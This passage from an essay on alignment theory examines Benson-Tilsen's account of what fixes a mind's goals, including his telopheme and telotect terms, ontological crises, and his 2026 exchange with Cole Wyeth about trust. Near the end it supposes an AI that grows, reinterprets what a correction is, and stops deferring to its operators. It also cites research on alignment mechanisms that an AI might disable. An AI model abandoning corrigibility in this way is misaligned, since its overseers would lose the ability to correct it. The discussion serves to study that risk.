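2. To refer to a real thing, a mind must have some way of getting to it, through whatever lies between them.
3. The thing may turn out to be different from what the mind now understands, so reference has to stay open to new understanding, perhaps radically new.
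4. If something in a mind has to stay open in this way, the mind's existing parts cannot fix all its relations in advance, so it cannot be just one more part among them.
5. If reference therefore runs through the whole mind, so do values.

Someone who learns a more abstract way to describe a thing still needs to refer to the thing. Benson-Tilsen observes that Maxwell's equations unify Faraday's experimental findings on electricity and magnetism but do not replace the experiments. To say anything about a particular experiment, a physicist has to connect the equations to it with specific calculations. Similarly, a value that is not tied to one situation still has to be connected to the situations it applies to.

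Benson-Tilsen had worked out part of this argument before the 2025 essay, in an exchange about the telophore. Nora Ammann, a commenter on the telopheme essay, suggested that a telophore does something like symbol grounding, which connects symbols to what they stand for. The telophore would translate a goal's description into effects on the world. She proposed the term "value grounding" and said that values have a crucial epistemic side, meaning that they depend on what a mind knows. He agreed and posted the blueberry passage from a work in progress.

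The weak point is the step from being open to being diasystemic, or running through the whole mind. Benson-Tilsen leaves this step as a question, and one of his own examples counts against it, since he judges a commitment to parliamentary government to be open but not diasystemic. He ends by calling reference "transsystemic", meaning that it points from inside the mind to what lies beyond it, which is different from being made up of everything in the mind.

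He also grants that if his hands were different but equally versatile, he would learn to refer to blueberries about as well as he does now. He would still value blueberries, so by the counterfactual test the particular shape of his hands does not determine whether he values them. In the 2023 vocabulary, hands seem to belong to the telophore. An outsider would need to know that he can refer to blueberries reliably, but not how he does it.

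A cleanly built mind would therefore avoid only part of the argument. The idealised agent keeps its utility function separate from everything else, including its skills. But the function scores descriptions of worlds, and something has to connect those descriptions to the worlds. The agent in the three-world example stored its value in one place, yet this connection still failed when it confused the routes to A and C. Benson-Tilsen's "big if" about translation concerns the same connection from the side of the specifier, who has to know that "forest" refers to forests for the agent now and still will once the agent understands forests in ways that nobody has yet thought of.

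### The later notes on the telopheme

Benson-Tilsen also has doubts about the telopheme beyond the argument from reference. In a different comment, Ammann wondered whether some telophemes, such as democracy or freedom, constrain what their telophores can be like. Benson-Tilsen conceded that the concepts as he had laid them out "don't really work", and answered that a liking for a certain process, or for certain qualities of mind, should count as a value in its own right. This blurs the line between telopheme and telophore, because a mind that values deciding things in a certain way has a goal that is partly about its own workings.

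He also added two notes to the essay, both before he published *Ah Motiva 2*. In one, he withdraws the comparison with a drive to protect children one does not have. He now thinks that no clear line divides the telopheme from the telophore, since he sees the telophore as a sort of meta-preference, or preference about preferences, such as preferring that one's preferences be coherent. The other concerns a mind that has to work out what it cares about after its understanding of the world has changed. If the mind prefers to settle such ambiguities by certain rules, he writes, that preference has to count as part of the telopheme. But he finds it plausible that nobody can make these preferences explicit, because they draw on the whole mind, and "if so, then the telopheme idea is just confused".

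Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which scores worlds A, B and C at 5, 8 and 10, discovers that a fourth world, D, is also possible. Its utility function has no score for D, because whoever wrote the function hadn't thought of D. If the agent gives D a score of 12, it brings about D, and if it gives D a score of 7, it brings about C. Whatever produces D's score determines the agent's ultimate effects as much as the original scores do, so specifying only the original scores leaves the outcome open.

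If a short, self-contained rule produces the number, the specifier can treat the rule as part of the telopheme and set it along with the scores. But the rule might be to score D as the agent would after full reflection. That rule is short to write down, but following it could depend on everything the agent knows and cares about. Two agents with the same scores and rule could still bring about different worlds because they had different memories, so knowing the scores and the rule would not screen off the rest of the mind.

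This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could write out in advance the ultimate effects of a mind that keeps discovering possibilities its makers never imagined, but a weaker reason to give up on dense determiners. Benson-Tilsen presents the dependence on the whole mind as plausible, not established. Even if the whole mind is involved, a small part of it could still settle most outcomes. An election counts every vote, yet a pollster can often predict the winner from a few thousand people. Whether minds work similarly is an open question. Someone who still hopes for a dense determiner has reason to look for it among the preferences by which a mind revises its other preferences, and would have to show that some small part of the mind settles where those revisions lead.

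## What lasts when a mind changes itself, and whether designers must know it first

A mind that keeps learning may change the things a specifier was relying on. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Benson-Tilsen compares such a mind to the philosopher Otto Neurath's ship, which its sailors have to rebuild while at sea. New ideas change how a mind uses its old ones, and a strong mind also applies its abilities to itself. He argues that observers can't be very confident that any given property will survive these changes unless they know which properties can.

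### The builder of the goal

Benson-Tilsen calls whatever produces a mind's goal the "telotect" (roughly "goal-builder"). *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* defines it as all the forces, processes and decisions that lead to a mind making some particular thing happen. The telotect produces both the telopheme, which is the statement of the mind's ultimate effects, and the telophore, which makes that statement work as a goal. He uses one word for whatever produces the two because he suspects that natural minds produce them together.

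Evolution is part of humanity's telotect, because it produced creatures that want things, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it is perhaps mostly not part of the telophore. A new constitution can be part of both. He borrows the metaphor of kicking away a ladder after climbing it. Once the telophore is in place, the mind would want the same thing even if it had reached that state another way.

Benson-Tilsen admits that the boundary is blurred. A person may want children partly because they know how evolution shaped them and wish to see more of themselves in humanity, so their history is still one of their reasons. He advises looking for whatever the telotect does not change. This works better for ruling out candidates than for confirming them, because something that has survived every change so far may not survive the next.

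### An agent that replaces its decision theory

His clearest example of exclusion is an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), which tells it to choose the act that causes the best results. Such an agent may rewrite itself to follow a different theory, which he calls "Son-of-CDT". He does not work through the case, but a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows why the agent would rewrite itself.

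Suppose the agent wants as much money as possible. On Tuesday a reliable predictor will scan it, and on Wednesday it will face two boxes and may take one or both. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the scan showed the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. On Wednesday CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

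On Monday, the agent can still affect the scan. If it rewrites itself to take only the closed box, it causes the predictor to put $1 million there. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, but gives the agent no reason to change how it responds to scans made before Monday, which it can no longer affect. The rewritten agent takes one box if the scan came after the rewrite and both boxes if the scan came before.

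The agent chose to discard CDT, and it still wants money. Benson-Tilsen concludes that CDT was not the agent's telophore, but that it was a main part of the agent's telotect because it shaped the replacement. The date that divides the two kinds of scan is a trace of CDT in the new theory. An observer who knew the whole new theory could ignore the agent's history, as the ladder metaphor requires, but few people would guess that such a theory existed without knowing where it came from.

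Many goals are more durable. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that a self-modifying AI could have any of many utility functions and choose to keep the one it had. His example is Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and so would refuse a pill that made him want to. Someone bent on murder could refuse the opposite pill for the same reason. A goal a specifier sets might therefore last, but the agent would have no reason to correct it if it were the wrong one. This assumes the goal still means the same thing to the agent after it has learned more.

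### When the concepts change

That assumption fails in an ontological crisis, when a mind's new understanding of what exists no longer fits the terms of its goals. Suppose (the example is not Benson-Tilsen's) that a mind wants as many trees as possible, then learns that thousands of aspen trunks can grow from one root system and form a single organism. It has to choose between a world with one aspen of 40,000 trunks, which has more trunks, and a world with 1,000 separate oaks, which has more organisms. The mind had never needed to decide which of these it meant by "trees", and it can't settle the question by studying aspens further.

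Benson-Tilsen suggests that a mind in this position might look at its past behaviour, infer what an agent that behaved that way would have been aiming at, and adopt that aim. If the mind had always planted for shade, it might decide that trunks were what mattered. But a different interpretation of the same behaviour could yield a different aim, so the outcome also depends on how the mind interprets itself.

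He had this kind of situation in mind when he added his correction to the April 2023 essay, which says that a mind starts incoherent and that "values have to be chosen". A specifier must therefore influence how the mind makes these choices, or accept whatever it chooses.

A cautious designer might try to avoid the choice by letting the mind act on new understanding only where the consequences have a clear meaning in its old concepts. Benson-Tilsen considered this in 2022. Under such a restriction, the mind could plant 50,000 separate oaks, which beats both of the other worlds whether trees are counted as trunks or as organisms, so it would never have to decide between the two. This works as long as the mind can find such options. He worries, however, that new understanding tends to bring new agency. If the mind takes in the understanding completely, its values shift. If it keeps the understanding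 at a distance, it ends up in conflict with whatever agency uses that understanding. This seems too strong for ordinary facts, since learning about aspen roots hardly creates a rival agent, but it is more plausible for new methods of planning or investigation.

### A commitment to parliament

Someone who cannot specify how a mind should value everything it will discover might instead specify how it should decide. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen calls a preference for a way of deciding a "process value", and his example is a commitment to parliamentary government. The commitment requires a parliament to settle budgets and laws through debate, negotiation and rules about who may speak when, but it does not favour any particular outcome. It also covers questions that nobody has thought of yet.

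He argues that such a commitment lasts only if the parliament can absorb new understanding. Suppose the members don't understand a new technology that gives great power to those who can use it. The parliament may seem comprehensive to them, since it can deal with anything they raise. Meanwhile, people with other aims master the technology. They have no reason to give up any control to the parliament, and in time they replace it.

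The new technology might also be a new way of thinking, which the parliament could not lock away like a weapon. To suppress it, the parliament would need what Benson-Tilsen calls the "Understanding Police", who would have to learn the new thinking well enough to recognise it in disguise. Likewise, a mind's rule for making decisions has to cover any new kinds of reasoning the mind develops, or other values in the mind will direct that reasoning and displace the rule.

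The argument applies only if a mind has competing values that could take over, though a mind that starts off incoherent will probably have some. Openness is also not enough to make a process last, because a parliament that takes every new idea seriously might be persuaded to dissolve itself. Even a process that lasts may be of little use to a specifier. Benson-Tilsen notes that predicting which worlds a parliament would prefer might require simulating its proceedings. That may not trouble a specifier who cares mainly about how a mind makes decisions, but one who wants forests would not know whether they would get them.

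### The case for asking first

A designer might hope to escape these difficulties by making something useful that has no goals. Benson-Tilsen's reasons for thinking that the question must come first are spread over his essays of April and September 2023. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. The only way we can see for an AI to be extremely useful is for it to reason about consequences, choosing actions by what they would bring about.
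2. Reasoning about consequences serves some end, so something has to determine that end.
3. If designers stop talking about "wanting", some other part of their plan still has to do the same work.
4. Designers who know how to make a mind's effects specifiable also know how the means of specifying them determines those effects.
5. Designers therefore need to understand what determines the effects of minds in general before they design a mind with effects that people can specify.

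For the third step, he adapts a programmers' joke that any sufficiently complicated program in a lesser language contains a slow and buggy version of half of the language Lisp. He expects that a plan which avoids the idea of wanting will likewise contain a bad version of that idea.

He illustrates this with a fictional dialogue about a proposal to make an AI safe by making it honest. The operators would ask the AI what each of its plans would lead to, and reject any with bad results. The critic replies that unless something aims the AI at good results, all its effective plans will have bad ones, so the operators will reject them all and the AI will be safe only because it does nothing useful. The proposal's defender then suggests asking the AI what it is trying to do, which brings back the idea of wanting. The defender also suggests training a second system to read facts from inside the first.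 The critic accepts that this could work for facts the trainers can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, but doubts that it would extend to those they can't.

The dialogue makes the third step persuasive for one plan, but it cannot show that every plan would go the same way. The first step depends on what people can currently imagine, and Benson-Tilsen allows that a search program that is not an agent might find crucial understanding. The largest gap comes just before the conclusion, because designers can understand how one mind's effects depend on its settings without understanding minds in general, and they might gain that understanding while building the mind. Engineers built working steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat, but this comparison would reassure designers only if they could survive their early failures, as the steam engineers mostly did.

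### Revising the concepts together

In September 2023 Benson-Tilsen proposed a way to make progress called a "hermeneutic net" (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation). He starts from the difficulty that concepts depend on one another. For example, researchers may want to define "corrigible" so that a corrigible agent does not optimise to deceive its operators. To check whether a definition achieves this, they need to know what "optimise", "deceive" and "operator" mean, and each of those raises questions about further concepts. Starting with one concept soon leads to too many questions to handle, and repairing one concept at a time may never lead to an improvement that requires changing several at once.

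He therefore suggests analysing all the relevant concepts together. For each one, researchers would collect examples, intuitions, formal definitions and inconsistencies. They would stop once they understood the concept well enough to use it in analysing related ones, even if they didn't understand it fully. He describes the method as untested brute force and the obvious thing to try.

A commenter objected that many of the concepts Benson-Tilsen lists belong to established fields, such as logic, probability, causal inference and physics, and do not need philosophers to redefine them. The commenter would take those as given and concentrate on less settled concepts, such as intelligence, agency and ethics. They accepted that questioning a mature theory could in principle be the key to alignment, but did not think it a promising approach.

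This is sensible advice about where to begin, since a project that questions everything has no obvious end. But a mature theory may not cover the use someone has in mind. Causal inference is well developed, yet Benson-Tilsen found that causes were the wrong way to understand "determines", and the broader kind of counterfactual he used instead still needs explaining. Researchers could follow the commenter's advice at first, and reopen an established concept only when it fails at a specific task.

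### The exchange with Cole Wyeth

The question came up again in 2026, in the comments on *We are confused about agency*. Cole Wyeth, who works in agent foundations, published the post on 17 February, according to the post list *agent foundations*. The title is a common saying in the field, and Wyeth was about 65 percent confident that it is false. Wyeth thinks agency resembles biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms. People can have the basic concepts for such a subject and still find it intricate.

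Benson-Tilsen answered that one could have said much the same about biology before Darwin, or before anyone knew how networks of genes regulate each other. He also raised his own question of what determines a mind's effects. Wyeth doubted that this question has a clean answer in general, and asked what determines how an embryo develops or how an ecosystem changes.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that the question may have no fully general answer and said he did not know how general an answer to expect. But he called embryos, and especially ecosystems, bad comparisons, because a mind can aim itself, at least to a large degree. An embryo carries out many narrow adaptations and will not get itself back on course if something disrupts it.

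That claim is too strong about embryos. In the 1890s the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. Still, an embryo recovers only in ways that evolution has equipped it for, whereas a mind can invent a new route to the same end. This difference is a reason to treat minds separately, but it does not show that anything small in a mind directs it toward its ends. It is also unclear whether an embryo lacks a dense determiner, because its DNA is tiny beside the adult body and settles much of the body's form, although nobody can simply write the animal they want into that DNA.

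Wyeth also doubted, based on theoretical computer science, that there is an elegant and complete theory of agents with limited computing power. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but said much deeper understanding is still possible. A laptop's operating system has to be complicated because it deals with a keyboard, a screen, wifi and much else. But programmers wrote it in layers and on clear principles, so people can understand it far better than a huge heap of machine code.

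#### Designing one mind

Wyeth's most effective objection was to the claim that designers must first understand minds in general. It is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. For example, programmers can write programs that they can verify, even though they cannot verify arbitrary programs. Computer scientists have proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, but it is easy to see that a program that only counts to ten will stop.

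Benson-Tilsen conceded that people may not need to understand all or most minds, and said that if he had written otherwise, he was mistaken or unclear. He agreed that the claim was wrong as Wyeth read it, but defended the passage as part of a longer train of thought. He still held that making even one working mind takes some wider understanding of minds, though he did not know how much.

The concession removes the fifth step of his argument as stated, but leaves a weaker, more plausible claim. People who write verifiable programs don't study all programs, but they rely on general theories of logic and of what programming languages mean. The designer of a predictable mind would probably need a comparable theory for at least one class of minds. Wyeth's comparison also leaves out growth, since a sorting program does not rewrite itself while it runs.

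#### Aiming at trust

Wyeth preferred to work on narrower confusions that matter for safety, such as how to make a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read, and what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it (corrigibility). Wyeth groups these under "understanding trust", a phrase associated with the researcher Abram Demski, because the first concerns people's trust in an AI and the second concerns the AI's trust in people. Wyeth argued that if trust is the goal, it is a strategic mistake to focus on the central question of what a mind is.

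Wyeth thought one person could assemble a picture of agency that explains it about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps a little worse. Benson-Tilsen called that a low bar, and the two agreed that it was not nearly enough for alignment. Wyeth thought the missing part was a set of specific concepts relevant to alignment, but Benson-Tilsen replied that those concepts are central to what a mind is. Another commenter suspected that researchers need even more, the kind of mastery that would let a biologist build working mitochondria from scratch.

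Benson-Tilsen resists the narrower approach mainly because of reflective stability, the survival of a property in a mind that can examine and change itself. He argues in *TsviBT's Shortform* that a highly capable mind needs a source of knowledge, which involves deep change. Deep change brings strong goal-pursuits that act on everything in the mind, and most things do not survive them. Anyone who relies on some element therefore needs a specific reason to think it will last. He told Wyeth that without an understanding of minds, researchers cannot say which elements "will actually stick around".

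Suppose designers work out exactly what it means for an AI to trust its operators' corrections, and then build an AI that does. As it grows, it may revise its idea of what a correction is, or conclude that deferring to people gets in the way of something else it wants. It would then no longer have that trust, even though the designers had understood correctly what the trust was.

How much this matters in practice depends on how far AI systems change themselves. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe the problem as designing alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it could. They observed that such problems were not obviously present in the language models of the time, so researchers disagreed about whether anyone has to solve them before safely delegating intellectual work to AI. They also proposed a mechanism by which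 the problems might arise in later models, and unstable preferences are one of its two risk factors.

Benson-Tilsen's evidence that anything survives deep change is slight. He told Wyeth that he could decide never to torture a person pointlessly and that, left to himself, he would never reverse that decision, however much he transformed himself. He admitted that he could not fully explain this sense. This is a forecast about himself, and nobody has watched a mind change that much. Even if he is right, the decision rules out one kind of act and leaves nearly all his other effects open, so an element can be stable without being a dense determiner.

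The argument from reflective stability shows that a precise account of trust would be incomplete if it ignored self-modification, but not that researchers must understand minds as a whole before they study trust. They could ask from the start what kind of trust a growing mind would choose to keep. That question is narrower than Benson-Tilsen's but includes the part of his question that he thinks people neglect.
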